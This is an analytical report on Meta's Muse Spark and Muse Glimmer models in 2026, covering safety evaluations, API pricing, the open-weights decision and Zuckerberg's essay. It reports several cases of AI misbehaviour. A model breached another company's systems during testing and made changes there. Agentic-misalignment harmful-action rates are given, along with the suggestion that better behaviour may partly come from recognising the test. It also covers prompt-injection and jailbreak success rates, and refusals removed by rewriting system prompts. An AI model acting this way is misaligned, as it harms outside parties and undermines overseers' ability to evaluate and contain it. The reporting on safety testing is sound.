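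On this evidence Meta put the remaining risk at moderate or lower. But all five tricks were fixed templates, which is a weakness in the test. A determined person would change approach after each refusal, and Meta lists such adaptive attacks as future work for chemistry and biology. It did test them on a wider range of forbidden requests, using another language model as the attacker over several turns. The attacks succeeded 44.6 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6 percent against GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. That test left out Meta AI's outer defences, so the product may do better, but the result makes it hard to treat the 98 percent as a measure of safety against someone who persists.

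Meta suspected that Muse Spark might help well-resourced experts develop new biological weapons. It postponed the full evaluation until a future deployment called for it, because the model was available only in Meta's own apps. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the existing safeguards adequate for the model's contemplating mode.

### What would survive publication of the weights

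Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a statement published on launch day, divides the company's protections into filtering training data, safety training, and guardrails in the product.

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is the safeguard that best survives a release of the weights. If Meta leaves a text out, the weights contain nothing learned from it, and an attacker has to find the text and train the model on it. But Meta measured Muse Spark's abilities after whatever filtering it had done, and still rated the model high.

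A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but its new owner may be able to undo it. The helpful-only version shows how much of that training Meta, at least, can remove. That version still refused some of the 44 attack tasks because a little safety data remained in its training. Meta got around most of those refusals by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and noticed no loss of quality in the answers. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can rewrite its system prompt, which Meta AI's users cannot do, and can also retrain the model.

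If Meta released the weights, the product guardrails and long-term monitoring of users would stay on its servers. Those measures were a large part of Meta's case for releasing a model with a high rating.

The published refusal rates are little help in judging the bare weights, because Meta measured them on the complete Meta AI system and gave no separate chemical and biological figures for the model alone. For cyber misuse, Meta tested both, and attacks succeeded 9.0 percent of the time against the model and 8.2 percent against Meta AI. In that area, most of the protection therefore seems to come from the model's training. That is encouraging for people who want open weights, but the result covers only attackers who send prompts, not those who retrain the model. Meta excluded retraining from the whole assessment because it assumed users would have no access to the weights.

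### Wang's explanation and the commercial one

Wang later gave biological risk as a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, according to telecomlive's account of his interview on the television programme Bloomberg Tech. He said the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", above all in biology, and that other risks were elevated too. His quoted words describe what the tests found, while the claim that Meta kept the model closed because it could not safely contain these risks in an open release comes from telecomlive's summary. The interview probably took place more than a month after the launch, since Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) presented its own conversation with Wang, published on 13 May, as the first in which he discussed the model.

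The April report supports him on biology. Under the framework, Meta could publish the weights of a high-risk model only with safeguards that hold up against retraining, and most of the safeguards it relied on stay on its servers. On the other risks, his claims are slightly stronger than those in the report, where Meta rated both cybersecurity and loss of control moderate or lower.

But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights closed. Fortune (2025) gives the usual one, that rivals can copy a published model, adapt it or turn it into a commodity. Meta had no API revenue to protect before Muse Spark 1.1, but Muse Spark powered its Meta AI assistant, and Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that giving a model away would be a harder decision once it became part of the product. Muse Spark was also the first result of a rebuilt training method in which Meta had invested heavily. Zuckerberg's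 July 2025 worry about models too big for most others to run applies less well to Muse Spark, because Meta itself called the model small.

Shortly before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta would release closed models first and open versions later, both to manage safety risks and to "protect specifications". It also cited a New York Times report from March that Meta had delayed the model, then code-named Avocado, because it performed worse than competing models. Wang therefore did not invent the safety reason after the launch, though it was not the only reason reported at the time. It is unclear whether the plan or the tests he mentioned came first, because the tests took place early in training and may have preceded the plan.

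Zuckerberg has described the company's principles differently. In September he argued that safety comes from checks and balances, not from restricting access, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and not release them. He meant wide access, which a closed product can also provide, and his example was cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers. In 2024 he had allowed that biology might be different. His view and Wang's can therefore both be sincere, though Zuckerberg's gives Meta less reason to keep weights private.

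Meta's hope of opening future versions is harder to reconcile with a decision based only on safety. Later versions would presumably be more capable, and so more dangerous if misused, unless Meta found lasting safeguards. Meta published the weights of a later version in October, after additional safety training, so biological risk was not a permanent obstacle.

Meta most likely had both motives for keeping the weights closed and never had to choose between them. Under the framework, staff write down the planned type of deployment at the start, which determines the tests. The April report covers a closed release in Meta's own apps. It does not include the retraining tests an open release would have needed, and it gives no sign that Meta considered publishing the weights and then decided against it.

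## Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2, sold to developers by the token

On 9 July 2026 Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 through its new Meta Model API. Its earlier API for Llama was a preview, and Meta's *Rate limits* shows that a team could send Llama 4 Maverick only ten requests a minute. The new service was also a preview, limited to developers in the United States, but it had a price list. New accounts got $20 of free credit, according to Quartz (2026).

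Meta made it easy for developers to switch to Muse Spark. A program written for OpenAI's API needs only a new address, key and model name, as de Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) explain in *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, and Meta also accepts requests in Anthropic's format. This helps Meta win customers from both companies, but those customers can leave just as easily. Zuckerberg hoped in 2024 that developers would standardise on Meta's models, but here Meta adopted its rivals' API formats.

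Meta trained version 1.1 mainly for agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a model, let it choose an action such as running a command or opening a web page, and feed back the result. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the model can divide a job among copies of itself, and it writes a script when that is faster than clicking through a screen. It scored 51 on the then-current Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) noted that Meta had not said how the model compared with the newest models from those two companies.

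### How the API changed the safety tests

In April, when people used Muse Spark in Meta's apps, Meta wrote the model's standing instructions and chose its tools. Developers who use the API do both themselves and also decide how many times the model may retry. Meta therefore focused its evaluation report for 1.1 on the API and treated the results as an upper limit on the added risk from all its products.

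The biggest change was in cybersecurity. On the Cybench hacking challenges, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 65.4 percent for the first Muse Spark to 92.9 percent. Meta had rated the cybersecurity risk moderate or lower in April, but now it could not rule out a high rating before safeguards. The chemical and biological rating stayed high. The model was still well behind others already on sale. On two harder hacking benchmarks, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, it solved less than 1 percent of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 26.0 and 14.8 percent.

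Meta reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower with safeguards adapted to the API. In one test, attempts to get help with cyber misuse succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 42.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. With these safeguards, the model also refused more harmless requests, 5.7 percent compared with 1.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 2.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

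Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. On AgentDojo, a standard test of this, the success rate of attacks fell from 11.9 percent to 0.7 percent. The rate of harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7 percent in April to 1.1 percent three months later. But the model's score on a test of situational awareness, roughly how well it can work out its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test.

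Meta tested agent attacks without any outer defences, since every developer's product will have different ones. It advised developers to add their own, including strict limits on which tools the model may use and an isolated workspace. Meta's customers therefore took on some of the responsibility for safety, while Meta kept the rest because requests still went through its servers.

### What a job costs

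Muse Spark 1.1's standard price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, the same as the later version 1.3. A large programming job might use 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which would cost $12.50 and $8.50, or $21 in total.

Input often costs less in practice, because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step and Meta charges only $0.15 per million for input tokens it has recently processed and stored. If 8 million of the 10 million input tokens are billed at that rate, the job costs $12.20. Output can cost more than expected, because Meta also bills for the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

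*Meta Sparks A Price War* lists what Meta's rivals charged for output in July. The news aggregator AskFuzz gives the standard price of Sonnet 5, for which Anthropic charged an introductory price until 31 August.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 2 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $4.25 | $8.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (standard price) | $15 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 |
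| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $100 |

Zuckerberg said Meta charged about 25 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI did for comparable models. That is roughly right for Sonnet 5's output but not its input, which costs $3 per million tokens. The whole example job would cost $60 at Sonnet 5's standard price and $21 at Meta's, or 35 percent as much. The gap is much wider for the three most expensive models, but those are not really comparable, since even Meta presented 1.1 as good value rather than the best model available.

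Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a model needs. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task on the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.21, so Meta's model was cheap but not the cheapest at that level of ability. The article also quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", and notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue.

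### Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code

On 5 August Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 at the same price, opened the API to more countries and launched a test version of Muse Code, a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and Muse Code plans it, writes the code and tests the result. According to ITEdgeNews' *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, it keeps several helper agents running throughout a session so they don't have to reread the same code for each request. It also records every step on the developer's computer and can resume after a crash. In one trial, it spent up to 24 hours at a time rewriting and measuring small programs for Nvidia processors.

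Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 and the Muse Code tool together so that each would work best with the other, according to a passage quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). This could protect some of Meta's business if it published the weights, because another company could host 1.2 but would not necessarily have the tool the model was trained to use. Meta's documentation, *Models*, describes 1.2 as having "slightly higher performance" than 1.1.

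### Paying with data

With version 1.2, Meta introduced a second price, which it calls the contributor tier. Developers who choose it let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's replies. They pay $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, so the $21 job costs $1.40. Vercel, which resells access, confirms in *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* that both tiers use the same weights. The main practical difference is the request limit, which is 60 a minute per team for contributors and 3,000 on the standard tier, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*.

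Meta gives up $19.60 on that job in exchange for a record of it. The record would show how the model handled a real codebase, where it went wrong and what the developer asked for next. Meta used its own models to generate practice tasks for training 1.2, but those tasks do not show what paying programmers want. Companies whose code is valuable or belongs to a client have good reason to pay the full price.

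Tunguz, a venture investor, called the arrangement "the ads model coming to AI" and wrote that no other model provider offered such an explicit trade on its API, which overlooks OpenAI. In the discussion paulkrush, *Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, one developer pointed out that OpenAI had long given free API use to customers who shared their data, though another replied that OpenAI's help page promised this only to "some" users. Meta's version seems more widely available and is easier to find on the price list.

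In September, Wang told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders chose the contributor tier, which could mean 10 percent or 60. By 12 October Meta was also selling Muse Code by subscription, and Amplifying's *Muse Code* found that subscribers contributed their data unless they turned the setting off. Later figures may therefore be harder to interpret.

### What published weights would do to this business

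If Meta published the weights of a model it was selling, other companies could sell the same model. They would not have to recover the cost of training it, so they could charge just above the cost of running it. Meta would have to match their prices or persuade customers to pay more for its own service.

This already happened with Llama. *Exploration Tier Details* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, priced a preview of Llama 4 Maverick at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Muse Spark is more expensive to run, because the version Meta opened in October uses 42 billion active parameters, about two and a half times as many as Maverick. If the price rose in proportion, output would cost about $1.50 per million tokens, roughly a third of what Meta charges. The estimate is very rough, since Cerebras charged more for the smaller Llama 4 Scout than for Maverick,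 but it suggests that another company could charge even less than Meta's low price.

Meta would also lose data, because it would no longer see every developer's prompts. The contributor tier works only if people use the model through Meta, though the tier's very low price might still attract them when they have other choices.

On the other hand, Meta would gain users who can't or won't send their code to its servers, such as banks and hospitals with strict data rules. Outside engineers might make the model cheaper to run, which would save Meta money on its own much larger use. Its standing with developers would probably also improve. In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, Osmani thought the decision to close the model was defensible but called Meta's history of open weights "one of its best assets". He suggested releasing a slightly older open model alongside the closed one, and in August Meta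 promised something similar with version 1.2.

Zuckerberg's complaint about margins is another argument for releasing the weights. If Meta mainly wants to force down what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, several companies competing to host a free model would do that more effectively than one cheap API. Meta can afford lower prices better than those two companies can, because its income comes from advertising. But releasing the weights would lower prices only if the free model were good enough to replace the expensive ones, and lower prices would hurt Meta too once it depended on API income.

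Meta could reduce the loss with a licence that lets people use the weights for free but requires companies that sell access to the model to pay a share of their revenue. These companies advertise publicly, have assets and sign contracts with large customers, so Meta could find out about a breach and sue. Most would rather pay or choose another model than be sued. A licence would do much less to stop an anonymous host abroad, or uses that Meta cannot see, such as a developer training a competing model on the outputs. It also would not stop criminals from removing the safeguards. Restrictive terms would therefore protect Meta's income better than they protect the public, and a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 would protect neither.

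### API revenue and the pressure to earn it

Meta has not published its API revenue. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, 26 percent more than a year earlier. For the API to bring in 1 percent of that, Meta would have to sell about 31 million of the $21 jobs in three months. The API had been open for less than three months when the quarter ended, and many of its users were paying the contributor price, so the API's share of revenue was probably very small.

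Meta is spending heavily on AI. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $34.9 billion for the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. That is more than half of revenue, and much of it goes on data centres. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion over the full year. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Long-term debt was $83.66 billion at the end of June (Meta, 2026).

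Meta is still very profitable. Its net income was $9.86 billion, even after a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The cash shortage therefore comes partly from legal costs and does not mean that advertising is failing to pay for AI.

Investors have reacted differently from one quarter to the next. Meta's shares dropped 4.2 percent in after-hours trading in July, when the company reported that free cash flow had fallen 91 percent to $784 million (Associated Press, 2026). Sharma and Kyal (2026), analysts at S&P Global, wrote of "increasing investor focus on spending discipline". In October the shares rose 2.9 percent after hours despite the negative cash flow. Just beforehand, another S&P analyst, Melissa Otto, had said that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns.

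On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Meta's business with companies would for now concentrate on charging developers for models and Muse Code, according to 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a Chinese report of the call. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, expected the opportunity to take several years to develop and said Meta would invest more as customers showed demand. Publishing model weights would therefore cost Meta little revenue now, but could weaken a business it has told investors to expect.

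Zuckerberg had larger hopes for Muse, a personal agent for consumers that shares the models' name. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, about a quarter of them used it daily, and over a quarter had bought something through it. He expected it to become highly profitable within a few years if computing costs kept falling. The agent business depends less than the API on keeping the weights secret, because a rival that downloaded the model would still have to build an agent and find customers.

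## Muse Glimmer and the August 2026 promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

On 10 August 2026, five days after it began selling Muse Spark 1.2, Meta promised to publish the weights of that model or one close to it. The same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and Zuckerberg explained his views on AI in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on Meta's website.

Zuckerberg and Wang worded the promise differently. Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, while Wang wrote that "a version of" it was coming, according to Arkolith's *Meta's Muse Glimmer Puts Local AI Agents Back in Play*. Axios' *Zuckerberg* also reported that a version of 1.2 was due in the coming weeks. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) omitted "a version of". Developers who had tried 1.2 through the API might have expected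 to download the same model, but Wang had not promised that. A version could be smaller or more inclined to refuse. Meta kept the promise as Wang had worded it when it released Muse Spark Open under a restricted licence in October, more than nine weeks later.

Zuckerberg committed Meta to even less in the essay. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" and gave no rule for choosing them. When he promised to open 1.2, it was Meta's most advanced model on the market, as Nolan noted, so the promise looked like a return to the Llama practice of publishing the best model. But he did not say that Meta would do the same with 1.3 or any later model. He promised that Meta's leading models would be easy to use, low-priced and widely distributed, all of which Meta can provide without publishing weights.

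### A model for laptops

Glimmer is meant for agents that work on the user's own computer, so that private documents or code never have to leave it. The model takes in text and images and writes text. According to Meta's description, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, Glimmer needs a machine with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory at full precision. Meta compressed the weights to about four bits each, a quarter of their original size, which brought the language model under 20 gigabytes. It offers one compressed version for machines with 32 gigabytes and another for those with 24. Across 15 benchmarks, compression made results 0.2 percent worse for the larger version and 1.0 percent worse for the smaller.

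A model also stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, which can take up a lot of memory in a long session. According to Raschka's figures, Glimmer uses about a sixteenth as much memory per token for these results as Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model of similar size.

To make Glimmer faster, Meta supplies a second, much smaller model that predicts the next 16 tokens at once. Glimmer checks all the predictions together, keeps the correct ones and replaces the first wrong one, so the text is as good as if Glimmer had written every token itself. On a MacBook with Apple's M5 Max chip, this raised the average speed from about 27 tokens a second to 50.

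Meta compared Glimmer with Gemma and with Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Glimmer beat Gemma on most of the tests, but the results against Qwen were mixed. Glimmer scored 75.5 percent to Qwen's 62.5 on one test of using software tools, and 65.9 to Qwen's 75.6 on one of operating a computer through its screen. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that American open models should be the best in the world, but Raschka found that Glimmer scored slightly below Qwen, a model of similar size, on the independent Intelligence Index.

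The Apache 2.0 licence covers the full weights, the compressed versions and the small guessing model. Businesses can build Glimmer into products without the user limit or compulsory label of the Llama licences. But Jewish World Review pointed out that users do not get everything that went into making it. Meta's one-sentence description of the training data, as a mixture of public data, data from other companies and information from Meta's own products, is not enough for an outsider to rebuild the model.

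### How Meta rated Glimmer's risks

Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark, so it does not count as a frontier model under Meta's scaling framework. Meta assessed it anyway and rated the risk moderate or lower in all three areas, but it tested Glimmer only for chemical and biological risk. Glimmer scored 37.0 percent on virology experiments, about midway between Llama 4 Maverick and the first Muse Spark. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles a real attacker would face and reached the same rating.

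For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta reasoned that the first Muse Spark had been rated moderate or lower and that Glimmer was broadly weaker. But Meta had rated Muse Spark as a closed model, assuming that nobody outside the company could retrain it, whereas anyone can retrain Glimmer. This probably made little practical difference for a small model when several comparable ones were already online, but Meta could not have used the same reasoning for Muse Spark 1.2.

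Meta also argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open-weight ones. Its framework does not normally allow this argument, since Meta is supposed to compare a model with a world that has no general-purpose AI. A comparison with open-weight models already available would have helped the case for opening Muse Spark too. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model in Meta's comparison, scored 58.9 percent in molecular biology and 59.6 percent on human pathogens, both higher than the first Muse Spark, and 48.0 percent in virology, which was slightly lower.

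Meta recommends that developers add their own safeguards, and agents built on Glimmer need them. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material the agent had to read, the attacks succeeded 28.4 percent of the time against Glimmer, compared with 25.6 percent for Gemma and 40.3 percent for Qwen.

### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated control

Zuckerberg had made the essay's argument two weeks earlier in the Wall Street Journal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that the main question about superintelligence was who would have access to it. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

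In the essay he argues that because people disagree about what a good life is, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so nobody could make one that was benevolent to everyone. He would prefer a world where people and businesses each have an AI that pursues their own goals, and where these AIs compete and check one another. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when they were in the wrong, but he expects courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He considers it most dangerous for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

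Most of this is an argument for wide access, which does not necessarily mean open weights. But only a copy of the weights protects users from a company that raises its prices, changes the model or cuts them off.

Computing power is a bigger problem for the theory. Zuckerberg discusses a self-improving AI that might get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity. Such a system could be more powerful than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. His answer is for Meta and other companies to build enough data centres to compete in self-improvement while devoting most of their capacity to users' goals. The balance of power would then depend on how a few companies divide their capacity between the two. A person running Glimmer on a MacBook would be more independent of those companies but could hardly check their power.

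### Cybersecurity and biological weapons

Zuckerberg's best example is hacking. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses. As in his 2024 letter, he relies on the security record of open-source software and on defenders having more computing power than attackers. He adds that defenders will sometimes have better models too, and cites Hugging Face's recent use of open models to patch vulnerabilities.

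Software does favour defenders in some ways. They can search their own source code, which attackers often cannot see, and copy one repair to millions of machines within hours. Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure in the long run, but the danger is greatest before that happens. A small hospital may run outdated software for years because it has no one to update it or the manufacturer has gone out of business. If everybody gets a new hacking tool on the same day, attackers can use it at once, while defenders still have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and install it everywhere.

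Zuckerberg's comparison leaves this out because he considers only two cases, one person with the tool and everyone with it. A third is that defenders get it first. He proposes something like this when he suggests that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public release. That is a sensible idea, and by proposing it he concedes that it matters who gets access first. Meta could give defenders a head start with an open model as well as a closed one.

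The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, and Zuckerberg seems to know this. In the Wall Street Journal he wrote that governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological risks. In the essay he asks governments to control dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster. Both measures would help whether or not Meta publishes any weights, because neither depends on everyone having a capable model. They would also take years, and Meta planned to release 1.2 within weeks.

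He gives two reasons the danger may be smaller than people fear: bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, and they may lack the financial motive that drives cyberattacks. The record is evidence, but it comes from a time when attackers had to supply all the skill themselves. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s without any hope of profit, and failed largely for technical reasons. Meta designed its tests to find out whether a model could supply such missing skill, and in April it could not rule that out for Muse Spark.

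Zuckerberg also writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear. Meta could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after a first bad case, but people would keep using weights they had already downloaded. Miotti, of Control AI, told Time in 2024 that attackers need to get lucky only once while defenders must be lucky every time. The first bad case might also be an epidemic, and although a hacked company can often restore its files from a backup, deaths from a disease can't be reversed.

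### Chinese models and distillation

Zuckerberg expects open models to make up a large share of AI use worldwide, and wants American ones to lead because they would spread American values. Nolan reported that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American ones. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because that would leave Americans with worse tools. He wants the US government to keep its controls on chip exports and ease the rules on training data, which he says put American developers at a disadvantage.

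Another of Zuckerberg's arguments supports keeping the best weights private. Companies copy each other's innovations within months, he writes, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If Meta published its best model, Chinese developers could study and adapt it immediately. Meta could keep its lead and still compete with Chinese open models by selling its newest model and publishing one that was a few months old. Zuckerberg does not draw this conclusion in the essay, but it is close to what Meta did in October.

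Zuckerberg also wants the United States to protect distillation. Meta trained Glimmer on the outputs of its own Muse Spark, but the dispute is over companies that train on a competitor's model without permission. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of this earlier in 2026, and that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that did it. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help. Zuckerberg responded that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

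That is a fair description of how people learn from a competitor's product. But a company that distils a model may go beyond observing it and send it huge numbers of prompts designed to draw out the abilities the company wants, perhaps through a service whose terms forbid this. Zuckerberg has a stronger argument when he says that all AI models derive from human knowledge. Companies that trained on other people's writing without asking have little standing to complain when someone trains on their models' output.

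The principle suits Meta's interests. Until July 2024 its Llama licences barred people from using Llama's outputs to train other models. By August 2026 Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably had more to gain from their models than they had from Muse Spark. If distillation were freely allowed, closed weights would also protect their owner less, so Meta would give up less by publishing its own. But Chinese developers could distil American models too, and Zuckerberg says he wants to slow those developers down.

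### The break-in during testing

On 5 August, the day it released Muse Spark 1.2, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Meta said a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given the model internet access, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It was the third such case in recent weeks, after incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had made changes inside the breached company's systems. Irregular called the event a basic configuration error rather than an escape from the test environment, according to Channelwise.

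That distinction matters for judging the loss-of-control risk. If Irregular is right, the model did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, but it still got into the systems of a company outside the test. Muse Spark 1.1 had failed almost every task on two difficult hacking benchmarks in July, so a low score on those does not mean a model is harmless to ordinary companies. Many people who download a model like this will set up its workspace less carefully than a professional testing firm would.

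### Objections from critics

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, referred to these incidents in his reply to the essay. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called on governments to help pause advanced AI development. The break-in is only weak evidence about superintelligence, since the immediate cause was a human mistake. But it counts against relying on companies to contain their models, because three of them had failed to do so within weeks.

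Zuckerberg had argued in the essay that delaying American releases by even a month could cost the United States its lead. In September he again rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company was responsible for making its own AI safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also pointed out, as Kanchwala reports in *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*, that companies face serious legal liability if their AI causes harm, and said Meta had delayed the rollout of Muse for additional checks. Liability gives Meta a good reason to be careful with a service it runs, but a weaker one to be careful with published weights, because a victim would have to find out which model the attacker had used and then show that Meta was to blame for something a stranger had altered.

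Matt Lane, senior policy counsel at the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026), agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, arguing that people need open models to understand and resist AI that others use to manipulate or cheat them. But he suspected that Meta was copying Google's strategy with Android, its phone operating system. Google gave the software away, won much of the market and then added parts that it controlled. If everyone ran AI designed by Meta, Lane wrote, "then we will have lost", even if it was fully open source.

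Glimmer gives Meta little control of this kind. Its licence allows anyone to change the model and keep using it without Meta, and developers can replace it with Qwen or Gemma fairly easily. Lane's comparison fits Meta's other products better. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 to work with its own coding tool, and it hopes billions of people will trust its personal agents with the details of their lives. Someone who had shared years of messages, habits and preferences with an agent would find it much harder to switch than a developer using Glimmer would.

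### The board's role in releases

Zuckerberg wrote that no one person, himself included, should decide how superintelligence is deployed. He said that Meta's independent directors would now approve the safety standards models must meet and check each release against them, and he encouraged other AI companies to do the same. Under the April framework, Wang and the director of alignment and risk make the release decisions, and the board only oversees compliance in general. The new arrangement would give the final say on the criteria to people who do not build the models.

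Zuckerberg did not say whether the review would come before or after a release, whether the directors could block one, or whether they would approve separate criteria for publishing weights, so it is unclear how much difference the review would make. The directors would also judge only safety, so even a strict board could not make Meta publish a safe model that it preferred to sell.

The directors' independence has limits too. Companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, held about 56.1 percent of the votes on 20 October, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders. That day they approved in writing a change to Meta's charter that creates non-voting shares, which will let Meta raise money and pay employees without weakening Zuckerberg's control. No other shareholder had to consent. A special committee of independent directors had reviewed the change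 first, so they do have a part in some important decisions, but the same majority can decide who sits on the board.

It is unclear whether the board has begun to approve release criteria. The closest follow-up was on 29 September, when Zuckerberg and other technology executives met President Trump at the White House. They agreed on voluntary commitments that included internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), a Danish report, quoted Zuckerberg as saying that all the companies' boards would review the auditors' reports. Reviewing audits gives a board less power than setting the standards for them. The agreement also does not show that Meta's board had approved any criteria by the time the company released Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open in October.

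## Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, the decision put off

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had still not published the version 1.2 weights it had promised more than three weeks earlier. People were now asking about the weights of both models. Wang discussed both in an interview with Bloomberg that day, and Zuckerberg posted a short message on X about what would come next.

### What Wang and Zuckerberg said

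SiliconANGLE reported from the interview that Meta had not decided whether to release the 1.3 weights. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* said the same and added that Meta still planned to release the 1.2 weights. 鲍's Chinese account, *Meta发布更强大AI模型，声称进一步缩小了与竞争对手差距*, attributed the plan for 1.2 to Wang himself. All three seem to rely on the same interview, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and none quotes Wang on the 1.3 weights. "Undecided" could mean that Meta's managers were arguing about the question or that they had not yet looked at it.

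None of these accounts gives a reason for waiting. Wang said Watermelon was on schedule and would be "extremely competitive", but he would not say when it was coming.

In his post, Zuckerberg said that open-weight releases of Muse Spark were next, along with a model he identified only by a watermelon emoji. He did not say which of the four existing versions of Muse Spark he meant, whereas in August he had specifically promised version 1.2. Someone who saw the new post on the day Meta launched 1.3 could easily have concluded that Meta was about to release the 1.3 weights, but releasing only the 1.2 weights would also fit what he wrote.

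The likelier meaning is 1.2, because Wang confirmed the plan for that version in his interview the same day and left 1.3 undecided. So neither of them promised to release the 1.3 weights, and Meta has not broken a promise by withholding them.

### A model for longer jobs

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) presents the model as an agent that can keep working on a long job. Given an open-ended goal, it gathers information from messy and conflicting sources, corrects gaps in its own plan and keeps track of what it has learned. It can also handle several tasks in one conversation, and is better than its predecessors at working out which task a user's interruption refers to. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it uses airflow simulation results and a 3D drawing of an aircraft wing to write an engineering report with design recommendations.

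Meta says it drew on "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and the API, but the API had been open for less than two months and Muse Code for four weeks.

Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with version 1.2 and two competitors. The results below are percentages from Meta's product page. The OSWorld figures count only tasks completed in full.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
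|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 32.0 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
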